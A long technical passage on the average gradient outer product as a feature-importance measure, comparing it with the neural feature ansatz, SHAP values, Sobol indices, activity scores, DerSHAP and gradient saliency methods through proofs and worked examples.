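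Replacing B with W in the earlier factorisation for functions of the form g(Bx) gives M = WᵀCW, where C is the average gradient outer product of g, the rest of the network. M is proportional to WᵀW if C is a multiple of the identity, which means that the rest of the network is equally sensitive to every output of the first layer. The factorisation doesn't guarantee this. In a linear network with two layers of equal strength, C is WWᵀ, so M is the square of WᵀW and must be raised to the power ½ to recover WᵀW. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear network with L layers needs the power 1/L. The choice of power can change the importance ranking when there are three or more features, because it can reorder the diagonal entries even though it leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

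The correlation between the first layer's Gram matrix and the AGOP was between 0.970 and 0.998 for four classification tasks on photographs of faces. For networks with five hidden layers on the 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer's weights near zero in the tabular experiments, and they found higher correlations in networks that start this way. A Pearson correlation depends mostly on the largest entries, so the two matrices can rank the weaker features differently even when the correlation is 0.97.

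They also used the AGOP to find features that a network should not be using. In one experiment, they added a small star to the corner of 1,000 pictures, gold for trucks and black for planes. Both matrices showed that the network relied on the star. This is a useful test because the experimenters knew that the star revealed the label.

In another experiment, a network recognised lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, and the AGOP diagonal was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by only 3.7%, while replacing the eye region marked by the diagonal lowered it by 27.2%. This test is better evidence than a plausible-looking heat map because it checks the AGOP ranking against how accuracy changes when pixels are replaced.

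### What the proofs cover

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz only in restricted settings. All of the results concern one trainable layer at a time, or a network that is linear:

- With one training example, it holds for any activation function and any depth, if the first layer starts at zero and the other layers stay fixed.
- With any number of examples, it holds under the same conditions after a single step of gradient descent.
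- For two-layer linear networks that start at zero, it holds at any step if the outer layer is random and fixed, and after two steps if the outer layer also trains.
- For deep networks with the common ReLU activation, max(t, 0), it holds on average if the later layers are random, fixed and infinitely wide and the inputs are Gaussian. The proof also uses a simplifying assumption about the independence of gradients.

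The first result is weaker than it may seem because it covers only one example x and weights that start at zero. Every update to W is then a column vector times xᵀ, so WᵀW and the gradient outer product are both multiples of xxᵀ and have to be proportional. The ReLU result assumes random later layers and applies to any first layer, trained or not, so it can't explain what training does. None of the results covers the usual case, a nonlinear network whose layers all train together on many examples.

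### Weights and AGOP that disagree

Boix-Adsera and colleagues call the ansatz an educated guess and derive an exact alternative. Suppose training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights with strength λ. Once training has converged, the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ ∇ℓ_i h_iᵀ

where h_i is the layer's input for example i and ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to h_i. The formula contains the slopes of the loss, not the slopes of the output alone, so the Gram matrix has no general obligation to match the AGOP.

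They then construct a case where the two are nearly unrelated. The network has two layers and must learn

f(x) = τx_1x_2 + x_3x_4

with τ = 0.02. Almost every input is the single point (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability p = 0.00001, the input is instead a random point whose four coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. The rare inputs are enough to make the network learn the x_3x_4 term, and this takes much larger weights than the x_1x_2 term, whose coefficient is fifty times smaller.

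However, the gradient at the common point is (τ, τ, 0, 0), because the slope in x_3 is x_4, the slope in x_4 is x_3, and both are zero there. The rare inputs have steep slopes in x_3 and x_4, but the average multiplies their contribution by p. The diagonal entries for the target function are as follows.

| Inputs in the average | M_11 and M_22 | M_33 and M_44 |
|---|---|---|
| The training distribution | 0.0004 | 0.000017 |
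| The random points only | 0.00067 | 1.67 |

In the trained network, the AGOP had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with WᵀW, while the exact formula had a similarity of 0.994. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also prove that, for any power of the AGOP, some choice of τ, p and λ makes its similarity with WᵀW arbitrarily small.

The AGOP correctly shows that small changes to x_3 and x_4 have no effect on almost all of the training data. But anyone who read the first row of the table as a list of what the network had learned would miss the network's largest term, and the ranking reverses by a factor of thousands when the inputs change. The data are artificial, but the same thing could happen with a fraud model whose most important rule applies to one transaction in 100,000.

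The ansatz usually holds more closely than this, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer a reason. For a broad class of kernel machines, the AGOP and a version of their own matrix are sums over pairs of training points that differ only in the similarity measure used to weight each pair. On an arithmetic task, the two similarity measures were almost exactly proportional.

They also ran the RFM algorithm with their matrix in place of the AGOP. Over 120 tabular datasets, the average accuracy was 85.2%, against 85.1% with the AGOP and 83.7% with neither matrix. So the accuracy of RFMs is evidence that rescaling the inputs helps, but not that the AGOP is the correct measure of importance.

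Networks can also differ internally while having the same AGOP. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks that learn a linear function. A two-feature example of their construction, with σ for the ReLU, is

f(x) = σ(x_1) − σ(−x_1)

g(x) = ½[σ(x_1 + x_2) − σ(−x_1 − x_2)] + ½[σ(x_1 − x_2) − σ(x_2 − x_1)]

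Both networks output x_1 for every input, so both have an AGOP with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. But every hidden unit of g responds to x_2. The Gram matrix of g is 4 times the identity, which gives the two features equal weight, so the ansatz fails for g.

Training doesn't seem to produce networks like g. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs and small enough starting weights, stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after each example, turns every hidden unit towards the target direction or its opposite. A perfect fit alone doesn't guarantee this, since g has zero error and gradient descent would leave it unchanged. The difference between f and g matters for understanding how the network computes its predictions, but not for identifying which inputs affect them.

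### When the AGOP finds the right features

The features a model has learned may not be the ones that matter for the outcome. For kernel machines, *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) proves that the AGOP diagonal can identify the relevant features long before the model predicts well.

One of their examples has d = 200 features, each +1 or −1 at random, and the outcome is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2x_3 plus a little noise. With about d² data points (40,000), a kernel machine still has a large error because it has not learned the triple product. But the first three diagonal entries of the AGOP already stand out with d^0.6 points (about 24).

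With somewhat more than d^p data points, a kernel machine learns only the terms that multiply at most p features. Its AGOP diagonal then approximates the mean squared slopes of that simpler part of the function. In the example, x_1, x_2 and x_3 all appear in the simpler part, so missing the triple product does not harm feature selection.

The AGOP misleads when a feature appears only in the higher-degree terms of the target function. For x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4, a kernel machine trained on roughly d points detects x_1 and x_2 but not x_3 or x_4. The near-zero AGOP entries for x_3 and x_4 describe the model accurately but wrongly suggest that the target doesn't depend on those features.

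Repeating the fit can solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues rescale each feature by its diagonal entry and fit again, much as an RFM does. Once x_1 and x_2 are amplified, the term x_1x_2x_3 becomes easier to learn, which reveals x_3 and then x_4. In a simulation with 500 features, this worked with about 270 fresh data points per round.

How much data the method needs depends on the function's leap complexity, which is the largest number of new features that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap complexity is 1 for the function above. For x_1x_2x_3 on its own it is 3, because no simpler term introduces any of the features first, and with 500 features the guarantee then requires more than 5 million points per round.

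The guarantees assume polynomial functions and independent features that are either Gaussian or ±1, conditions that real tables rarely meet. They also apply to a modified algorithm that draws new data in every round, renormalises the weights, and adds a small constant to each weight so that no feature can drop out for good. Zhu and colleagues found these changes essential in their experiments on functions like the last one, so the guarantees may not hold for a standard RFM.

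The same group, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), later analysed the full matrix in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*. They study functions of a few linear combinations of ±1 features, and prove that the leading eigenvectors of a kernel machine's AGOP recover the span of those combinations if the part of the function the machine can learn already involves all of them. A single RFM update then amplifies the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged.

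This theorem requires that no single feature carries too much of the relevant subspace. It therefore excludes functions that depend on only a few individual features, which the 2025 theorem covers. This may be a limitation of the proof, since the paper's experiments suggest that recovery works more broadly.

### Noisy labels

All of these theorems allow some random noise in the outcome, but wrong class labels can do much more damage. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found this in arithmetic tasks, including one where the model must predict the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers is divided by 61. RFMs and neural networks both solve this task perfectly when the training labels are correct. When Pasternak replaced up to 32% of the training labels with wrong ones, the networks stayed above 80% accuracy on test data, while the RFMs ended up 68 percentage points behind.

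The loss could come from the kernel regression or from the AGOP step. To separate the two, Pasternak gave the kernel machine the first-layer outputs of a network trained with 16% noise. The kernel machine reached nearly perfect accuracy at every noise level, so the regression can handle wrong labels if it has good features. This comparison favours the network somewhat, because its first-layer outputs are nonlinear and the AGOP can only stretch and rotate the inputs. But random features with the right structure for the task also outperformed the RFM by a wide margin, even though they contain nothing learned from the data, so the AGOP step is probably the main weakness.

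A likely explanation is that the RFM fits nearly every wrong label. That requires steep slopes between neighbouring points with conflicting labels, and the AGOP squares those slopes. The AGOP would still describe the model accurately, but the model has learned a lot of noise.

Pasternak's modified algorithm transforms the labels with the inverse of the kernel matrix before fitting, penalises large weights more, and averages the AGOP over several rounds, counting rounds with a high training loss less. These changes closed 64% of the gap to neural networks on average. The experiments cover only mathematical tasks, so it is unclear how much label noise distorts the AGOP on ordinary tabular data.

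### A tree of local models

A single average mixes groups of inputs for which different features matter, which is one reason Beaglehole and colleagues built xRFM. xRFM fits a quick RFM to a sample of the data, takes the leading eigenvector v of its AGOP, and splits the data at the median of vᵀx. It repeats this within each half until every group holds at most about 60,000 points, then trains a separate RFM on each group.

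They tested the method on their synthetic function that switches between two sets of features with the sign of x_0. The first split was on x_0, and the two local AGOPs then picked out the correct features on each side. Because the correct features were known, this is evidence that the method can separate such groups. However, the algorithm always cuts at the median, so the test is a favourable one if the switch happens near the median of x_0. If the switch affected only the top 5% of values, the first split would leave one group mixed.

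Small datasets are not split. The California housing and breast cancer data each fit into one group, so their AGOPs are ordinary global averages. The forest cover data were split, but the local matrices mostly showed the same pattern.

The local models vary more on the New York taxi tip data. Pickup location was important in one local model and less so in another. The off-diagonal entry for the fare code and a local transit tax was neutral or positive in two of the three models that Beaglehole and colleagues display, and negative in the third. These differences might reflect different kinds of trip, or they might come from the fitting, since each local model has its own training data and settings. Refitting the models on resampled data would help to distinguish between these explanations.

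On the breast cancer data, the AGOP's diagonal and leading eigenvector rank different features highest. The largest diagonal entry is for the mean number of concave points on the cell nuclei, which earlier medical work had linked to malignancy. The eigenvector's largest component is for the standard error of the nuclei's compactness, and it has the opposite sign to the component for concavity. Beaglehole and colleagues take this to suggest that benign cells are less uniform in compactness than malignant ones.

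As with the house prices, the only support for these readings is that they make medical sense, and nobody knows the true ranking for this model. The eigenvector alone also can't support the suggestion about compactness. It shows that the model's output responds in opposite ways to the two features, but because its overall sign is arbitrary, the gradients are needed to determine which feature raises the predicted risk.

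## When do the AGOP and Shapley values rank features differently?

When features are independent, the AGOP diagonal and the mean absolute SHAP values give nearly the same ranking on a linear model, but they can disagree badly on nonlinear models. A chain of inequalities shows how the rankings can differ. Everything below assumes independent features, because most of these formulas fail when features are correlated.

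### Splitting the model into components

The ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance) writes a function as a constant plus one component for each set of features:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

The constant f_0 is the average output. f_1 is the change in the expected output once we know x_1, and f_12 is the change once we know both x_1 and x_2, minus f_1 and f_2. Each component averages to zero over any one of its features, so the components are uncorrelated and their variances add up to Var(f). We write σ_u² for the variance of the component for the feature set u.

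Take f = x_1·x_2, where both features are normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The decomposition is

x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1 − 1) + (x_2 − 1) + (x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 1)

Each of the last three terms has variance 1, so Var(f) = 3.

SHAP values follow directly from the components. The expected output given the features in S is the sum of all components whose features lie in S. When features arrive one at a time, f_u therefore enters the sum at the moment the last member of u arrives. Each member of u comes last in the same fraction of orders, so the Shapley rule divides f_u equally among them:

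φ_i(x) = Σ f_u(x) / |u|

where the sum runs over all sets u that contain i, and |u| is the number of features in u. In the example, φ_1 = (x_1 − 1) + ½(x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 1). *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces this formula to work on cooperative games from 1963, and *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) uses it to compute exact SHAP values for models with a known decomposition.

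The same argument works for variances, as *PDD-SHAP* (2022) points out. Let the value of a group of features be the variance of the expected output given those features. Feature i then receives Σσ_u²/|u|, and dividing by Var(f) gives its Shapley effect. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, stress that Shapley effects are never negative and add up to one. A feature's total Sobol index instead counts the full variance of every component that includes the feature, so it equals Σσ_u²/Var(f). These indices add up to more than one if there are interactions.

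### The chain from SHAP values to the AGOP

Because the components are uncorrelated, the mean squared SHAP value is Σσ_u²/|u|². This gives

E[φ_i²] = Σ σ_u²/|u|² ≤ Σ σ_u²/|u| ≤ Σ σ_u² ≤ C_i M_ii

with every sum again over the sets that contain i. From left to right, the quantities are the mean squared SHAP value, the Shapley effect times Var(f), the total Sobol index times Var(f), and the diagonal entry times a constant C_i. M_ii here is the population value, the EGOP entry. For the product x_1·x_2 above, the four numbers are 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 2.

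The first two inequalities hold because |u| is at least 1. The last one uses the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function of one variable can vary when its slope is small. If g has mean zero, then E[g²] ≤ C·E[(g′)²], where the constant C depends only on the distribution of the variable. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* applies this to the sum of all components that involve x_i. For any fixed values of the other features, that sum has mean zero in x_i and the same slope in x_i as f. Averaging over the other features gives the last inequality.

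So a small enough diagonal entry guarantees a small Shapley score. For a feature that is uniform on [0, 1], C_i is 1/π², so an entry of 0.01 implies a root-mean-square SHAP value of at most 0.1/π, or about 0.032. The mean absolute SHAP value is never larger than the root mean square, so the same bound applies to it. But a feature with a large entry can still have a Shapley score close to zero.

### Checking the constant

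C_i depends on the spread of the input. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) lists C_i as (b − a)²/π² for a uniform variable on [a, b], as the variance for a normal variable, and as 4/λ² for an exponential variable with rate λ.

Some papers print the wrong constant in the upper bound on the total Sobol index. On [−1, 1] the constant should be 4/π², but Constantine and Diaz's theorem has 1/(4π²), which is 16 times too small. For f = x, the only feature has a total Sobol index of 1, a mean squared slope of 1 and a variance of 1/3. The printed constant gives an upper bound of 0.08, which is below the true index, while the correct one gives 1.22. *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) repeats the error. Anyone who used the printed constant to discard features could discard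 some that matter.

For some inputs, no finite constant exists. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* gives the example of a variable uniform on two separate intervals, (0, 1) and (2, 3). A function can equal 0 on the first interval, rise in the gap, and equal 1 on the second. Its slope is zero at every possible data point, yet its variance is ¼. A model that separates two clusters of customers could behave like this, as could any model whose output is a step function.

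Heavy-tailed inputs, whose extreme values are more common than under an exponential distribution, can also lack a Poincaré constant. In *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024) handle these inputs by multiplying each squared slope by a weight that depends on x_i before averaging. Weights can also tighten the bound for inputs without heavy tails. For example, if a feature is uniform on [0, 1], the weight x_i(1 − x_i)/2 makes the bound exact when f is linear in that feature.

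### How well the guarantee works

Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, tested the bound on a standard function of 20 inputs with a mixture of distributions. Ten of the inputs have almost no influence. The table shows four of the 20.

| Input | Distribution | Mean squared slope | Upper bound on total Sobol index | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
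| X9 | Uniform | 2,250 | 0.230 | 0.192 |
| X3 | Exponential | 31,653 | 7.981 | 0.165 |
| X2 | Normal, narrow | 2,857 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| X14 | Gumbel | 43 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The bound was at most 0.014 for all ten unimportant inputs, so it would have correctly screened them out. Multiplying by C_i also corrects the raw slope for X2, because the function is steep in X2 but X2 hardly varies. It doesn't correct the slope for X3, which has by far the largest mean squared slope but not the largest index. The bound for X3 is about 8, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. Lamboni and colleagues suspect that the exponential distribution occasionally produces large values at which the function is very steep.

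The guarantee requires C_i M_ii to be small compared with the variance of the output, and a small share of the diagonal doesn't ensure this. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) studied a model of an electric power grid whose output is the voltage at one node. The power at node 4 had the second-highest total Sobol index, 0.22, but at most 0.003% of the diagonal's total. If these estimates are accurate, the inequality implies that the slopes for other features are enormous, at least at a few input points, which makes node 4's share tiny. Bar charts usually show shares, so a reader could easily mistake a small share for proof that a feature is unimportant.

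### Steep features with small effects

A function can be steep without its value changing much, if it keeps going up and down. Consider

f = x_1 + 0.1·sin(10πx_2)

with both features uniform on [0, 1]. The slope in x_1 is 1. The slope in x_2 is π·cos(10πx_2), whose mean square is π²/2. The variances are 1/12 for the first term and 0.005 for the second.

| Score | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP diagonal | 1 | 4.93 |
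| Share of output variance | 94% | 6% |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.064 |

The function has no interactions, so the variance shares equal both the Shapley effects and the total Sobol indices. The AGOP diagonal ranks x_2 first by a factor of almost five, but every Shapley-based score ranks x_1 first by a wide margin. Doubling the frequency of the sine would quadruple the AGOP entry for x_2 and leave the SHAP values unchanged.

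Both rankings describe the model correctly, but for changes of different sizes. Moving x_2 by t changes the output by a root-mean-square amount of about 0.14·|sin(5πt)|, while moving x_1 by t changes it by exactly t. So x_2 has the larger effect for changes of up to about 0.13, and x_1 does for larger changes. The AGOP is the right score for measuring how sensitive a prediction is to small measurement errors, while Shapley values are better for explaining why predictions differ across the dataset.

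A loose bound causes a conflict only if it is looser for some features than for others. In the sine example, C_i M_ii is 1.2 times the true variance contribution for x_1 and 100 times for x_2. Weighting the slopes by x_2(1 − x_2)/2 wouldn't help much, since it only lowers the bound for x_2 from 0.5 to 0.41, and the true value is 0.005. Kucherenko and Iooss give an example where the rankings match, a product of eight V-shaped functions for which the bound is about 4.9 times too high for every feature. They expect similar rankings for linear and nearly linear models, but warn that the rankings can be very different for highly nonlinear ones.

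Sobol' and Kucherenko published their own example of conflicting rankings. It has four features, all uniform on [0, 1]:

f = Σ (x_i − ½) + 50(x_1 − ½)(x_2 − ½)⁵

| Score | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP diagonal | 1.22 | 3.26 | 1 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Shapley effect | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

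The fifth power is nearly flat in the middle of the interval and steep near the ends, which raises the AGOP entry for x_2. The variance-based scores are equal for x_1 and x_2 because both take part in the same interaction. The interaction doesn't affect the mean absolute SHAP values, because it makes the SHAP values of x_1 and x_2 larger at some inputs and smaller at others, and these changes cancel in the average.

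### Interactions

Rankings can also conflict when the function doesn't oscillate, because Shapley values split an interaction among its features, while the AGOP counts it in full for each one. Let f = x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3, with independent standard normal features. The AGOP diagonal is (1, 1, 0.36), which equals the total Sobol indices times Var(f), so the Poincaré inequality holds with equality here. But the mean squared SHAP values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.36, because x_1 and x_2 each get half of the product, and squaring that half gives a factor of a quarter. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.48. Both SHAP measures therefore rank x_3 first, while the AGOP ranks it last.

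The Shapley effects are in the same order as the AGOP because they divide the variance of the interaction by two, while the mean squared SHAP values divide it by four. So two scores that both use the Shapley rule can rank different features first. The gap between the AGOP and the mean squared SHAP values grows with the number of interacting features. For a product of k standard normal features, each AGOP entry is 1 and each mean squared SHAP value is 1/k².

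The AGOP's order seems better here for deciding which feature to keep. Replacing x_1 with its average would eliminate the product and reduce the output's variance by 1, whereas replacing x_3 would reduce it by only 0.36. SHAP values have a different purpose, which is to divide the credit for a prediction among the features so that the parts add up.

### When the rankings have to agree

For normal inputs, one can check cheaply whether a conflict is possible. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, derive a lower bound on the total Sobol index from the mean slope. The argument also works for SHAP values. If x_i is normal with variance s_i², its covariance with the output is s_i² times the mean slope, and only the component f_i contributes to that covariance. The variance of f_i is therefore at least s_i² times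 the square of the mean slope, and the mean squared SHAP value is at least as large as the variance of f_i. Combining this with the chain gives

s_i² (E[∂_i f])² ≤ E[φ_i²] ≤ s_i² M_ii

The Shapley effect and the total Sobol index, each multiplied by Var(f), lie in the same range. The width of this range is s_i² times the variance of the slope, so the scores must be close when the slope is nearly constant over the data. For example, if s_i = 1, the mean slope is 2 and the mean squared slope is 4.4, the root-mean-square SHAP value is between 2 and 2.1. If the ranges for two standardised features don't overlap, all of these scores rank the two features in the same order.

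The mean slope can be computed from the gradients already used for the AGOP, so anyone who reports the diagonal could also report this range. For a sine or a pure interaction between centred features, the mean slope is about zero and the range is almost uninformative, which is a useful warning.

### Activity scores

Constantine and Diaz wanted a ranking of single features that uses the leading eigenvectors of the matrix. Their activity score for feature i is

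α_i(m) = λ_1w_i1² + … + λ_mw_im²

where λ_j is the j-th largest eigenvalue and w_ij is the i-th component of its eigenvector. If m = d, the score is exactly M_ii. A smaller m drops the contributions of the weaker directions, so the score can only be lower.

A low activity score is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is unimportant than a low diagonal entry is. For f = (x_1² + x_2²)/2 on the square from −1 to 1, the scores with m = 1 can come out as ⅓ and 0, although each feature accounts for half of the variance. The guarantee holds only if one adds the first dropped eigenvalue, λ_{m+1}, to the score. In this example that eigenvalue is also ⅓, so the bound does not rule out that x_2 matters.

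Truncation also changes the ranking in their piston model. The activity scores with m = 1 follow the leading eigenvector and rank the piston's weight above the spring coefficient. The full diagonal ranks the spring coefficient higher, which matches the total Sobol indices (0.067 for the spring coefficient and 0.051 for the weight). Constantine and Diaz don't claim that activity scores are better than existing measures. Since the full diagonal also needs no eigenvectors, there seems to be little reason to truncate when the aim is to rank single features.

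### Replacing slopes with longer steps

Yue and Ökten change the slopes themselves. Their global activity scores replace the partial derivative with the average slope between two random values of the feature:

[f(x with x_i replaced by v_i) − f(x)] / (v_i − x_i)

where v_i is an independent draw from the distribution of x_i. They form the average outer product of these quotients and compute scores from its eigenvectors as before. Because v_i can be far from x_i, short oscillations mostly cancel.

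For normal inputs and quadratic functions, the full score with m = d equals the total Sobol index times Var(f). For f = x²/2 with x standard normal, both quantities are ½, while the mean squared slope is 1. In Sobol' and Kucherenko's example, the full scores are 1.22, 1.58, 1 and 1. They still rank x_2 above x_1, but by a much smaller margin than the AGOP does. In the sine example, the full scores are 1 and about 0.87. They rank the features correctly but still greatly overstate the importance of x_2.

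Yue and Ökten's main test adds random noise to a function of ten inputs:

f = Σ i·x_i + 10(x_1x_2 − x_9x_10) + kε

where ε is standard normal and the inputs are uniform between −½ and ½. Without noise, all the full scores give the same ranking as the total Sobol indices. At k = 0.01, the mean squared slopes still rank most inputs correctly but badly distort their relative sizes, while the full global activity scores are almost indistinguishable from the Sobol indices. At k = 0.1, the mean squared slopes and the activity scores fail to identify the important inputs, and the global scores misplace only inputs 1 and 6. At k = 1, the global scores deteriorate too. An older method due to Morris, which averages the absolute change in the output over coarse steps, was at least as robust.

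This test mainly reflects how the slopes were estimated, rather than the AGOP itself. Yue and Ökten estimated each slope from two evaluations a distance of 0.001 apart. If each evaluation has fresh noise with k = 0.01, the error in the estimated slope has a variance of 2 × 0.01²/0.001² = 200. This adds 200 to every diagonal entry, while the largest true entry is about 108. The failure wouldn't occur with a trained network, because it returns the same output every time for the same input and automatic differentiation gives its slopes exactly.

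However, a network can have fixed ripples, and longer steps reduce their effect. The ripple 0.01·sin(1000x_1) adds about 50 to the AGOP entry but only about 0.3 to the global score on [0, 1]. The global score takes more computation, though. Yue and Ökten use 10d + 1 evaluations per sampled input, whereas a network's full gradient takes one backward pass.

### A Shapley value made from the AGOP

Duan and Ökten apply the Shapley rule to the AGOP itself. They define the importance of a group of features as the sum of its diagonal entries plus the absolute value of the off-diagonal entry for each pair in the group. The Shapley rule splits each pair's entry equally, so the score for feature i is

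M_ii + ½ Σ |M_ij|

with the sum over all other features j. They call the method DerSHAP.

According to Duan and Ökten, scoring one feature takes O(dN) computation for N sampled inputs, while the general Shapley formula has 2^d terms. Scoring all the features takes d + d(d − 1)/2 averages, which amounts to computing the whole matrix. This is still far less computation than 2^d terms require, but the reduction comes from defining group importance using only pairs of features, so the method isn't a faster way to compute ordinary SHAP values.

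They also present DerSHAP as capturing second-order interactions "via mixed partial derivatives". This is wrong, because the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP don't measure interactions. For f = x_1 + x_2, each feature scores 1 + ½ = 1.5, where the ½ comes from the off-diagonal entry even though the features don't interact. For f = x_1x_2 with features centred at zero, the off-diagonal entry adds nothing to the score, although the function consists entirely of an interaction.

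DerSHAP can still resemble SHAP. For a linear model with coefficients β, the score simplifies to ½|β_i|(|β_i| + Σ|β_j|), where the sum now covers all features. This always ranks features by |β_i|, as SHAP does when the features have the same distribution. The AGOP diagonal squares the coefficients, which gives the largest ones a greater share of the total, and DerSHAP's off-diagonal terms partly reverse this. In the earlier linear model with coefficients 3, −2 and 0.5, the share of x_1 is 55% by mean absolute SHAP value, 59% by DerSHAP and 68% on the AGOP diagonal.

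That may explain one of Duan and Ökten's results. In a model of HIV infection with 27 parameters, activity scores and DerSHAP agreed on the four most important parameters, but DerSHAP gave higher scores to many of the others. The death rate of infected cells had less than 5% of the total activity score but more than 5% of the total DerSHAP score. Some researchers simplify a model by fixing any parameter below 5% at a constant value, so the choice of score would change which parameters they fix. Duan and Ökten attribute a similar difference in an Ebola model to interactions, but the linear example shows that such differences can arise without interactions.

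They then compared DerSHAP with SHAP on two datasets. For a linear regression that predicts Amazon's closing share price from four features, the two methods ranked the features identically and took about the same time. This was an easy test, since three of the four features have a correlation above 0.999 with the closing price.

Duan and Ökten compared DerSHAP with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted linear regression. They used a support vector regression, a smooth kernel model, fitted to the Boston housing data with eight features. The two methods gave the same two leading features but differed on the third and fourth when KernelSHAP used a reference sample of 50 houses. With 490 houses, the third and fourth features matched too, but KernelSHAP took 3.7 hours, compared with 7 seconds for DerSHAP.

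KernelSHAP and DerSHAP ranked features differently for a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. KernelSHAP put the share of lower-status residents first, while DerSHAP put it third. DerSHAP also gave almost no importance to the distance from employment centres, which had a non-negligible KernelSHAP score. We can probably learn little from this comparison about how either method measures importance, because the model's output is a step function and DerSHAP estimated its slopes over intervals of a millionth. The estimated slope would have been exactly zero at nearly all of the 10,000 sampled points, so DerSHAP's scores must have come from the few points right next to a step.

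## What does averaging fix in gradient saliency, and what does it leave?

Any score built from slopes fails on a step function, because the function's slope is zero at almost every input. Gradients also have less obvious weaknesses, some of which affect only the saliency map of a single input and shrink with averaging over a dataset, while others remain in the AGOP.

### The AGOP as a second moment

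Write g_i for the gradient at input x_i, whose absolute values are the saliency scores, and ḡ for the average of these gradients. The AGOP then splits into two parts:

M = ḡḡᵀ + (1/n) Σ (g_i − ḡ)(g_i − ḡ)ᵀ

The AGOP matrix M is the sum of two parts: the outer product of the average gradient with itself, and the covariance matrix of the gradients. Statisticians call this sum the second moment. The diagonal entry M_jj is the square of the mean slope in feature j plus the variance of that slope.

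With only one input, the gradient has no variance, so M_jj is the squared saliency and ranks features the same way saliency does. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, therefore treats saliency as the one-input case of the AGOP.

For the earlier product x_1·x_2 with independent standard normal inputs, saliency ranks each feature first at half of the inputs. The mean gradient is zero, which wrongly suggests that neither feature matters. Both AGOP diagonal entries are close to 1 in a large sample, and this value comes entirely from the variance of the gradient.

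Katakam argues that gradients cancel in this way on an XOR task, where the label depends on whether two binary features differ, and that every method based on first derivatives therefore fails. The argument works for an average of signed gradients, but it can't explain a poor result for the AGOP diagonal, which averages squared gradients, and these can't cancel because they are never negative.

### Averaging slopes or squared slopes

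Saliency maps of images usually look noisy. To find out why, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a very short path. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the path correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over N copies of the input with random noise ε_k added:

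SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + ε_k)

Averaging the gradients over about 50 noisy copies of the image was enough, and noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range generally gave the clearest maps. The maps were judged by eye because the correct ones were unknown.

SmoothGrad averages signed slopes and the AGOP averages squared ones, which makes a large difference when the function has ripples. The function f = 2x_1 + 0.01·sin(1000x_2), with both features uniform between 0 and 1, has the same small, fast ripple as before.

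| Score | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency at one input | 2 | anywhere from 0 to 10 |
| SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 | 2 | about 0 |
| AGOP diagonal | 4 | about 50 |

Saliency ranks x_2 first at about 87% of inputs, while the AGOP ranks it first on any large sample. Averaging the squared gradients therefore makes the ranking stable but doesn't remove the ripple. SmoothGrad removes the ripple, but in the product x_1·x_2 it would also cancel the real effects near the origin.

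*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) gives SmoothGrad-Squared as the average of the squared gradients of the noisy copies. This is the diagonal of an AGOP computed on noisy copies of one input instead of a dataset. A third variant, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. By the split above, SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad.

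*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) shows that VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient itself. For a small noise variance σ², feature j's VarGrad score is approximately σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives that involve feature j. The score is therefore zero for every feature of a linear model.

Even so, the two variants that use squares, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, far outperformed a random ranking in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which removes the pixels a method ranks highest and retrains the network. Plain gradients did no better than random, and SmoothGrad didn't improve on them. One possible reason is that the useful sign of the gradient varies across photographs. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which may be dark on a bright background or bright on a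 dark one.

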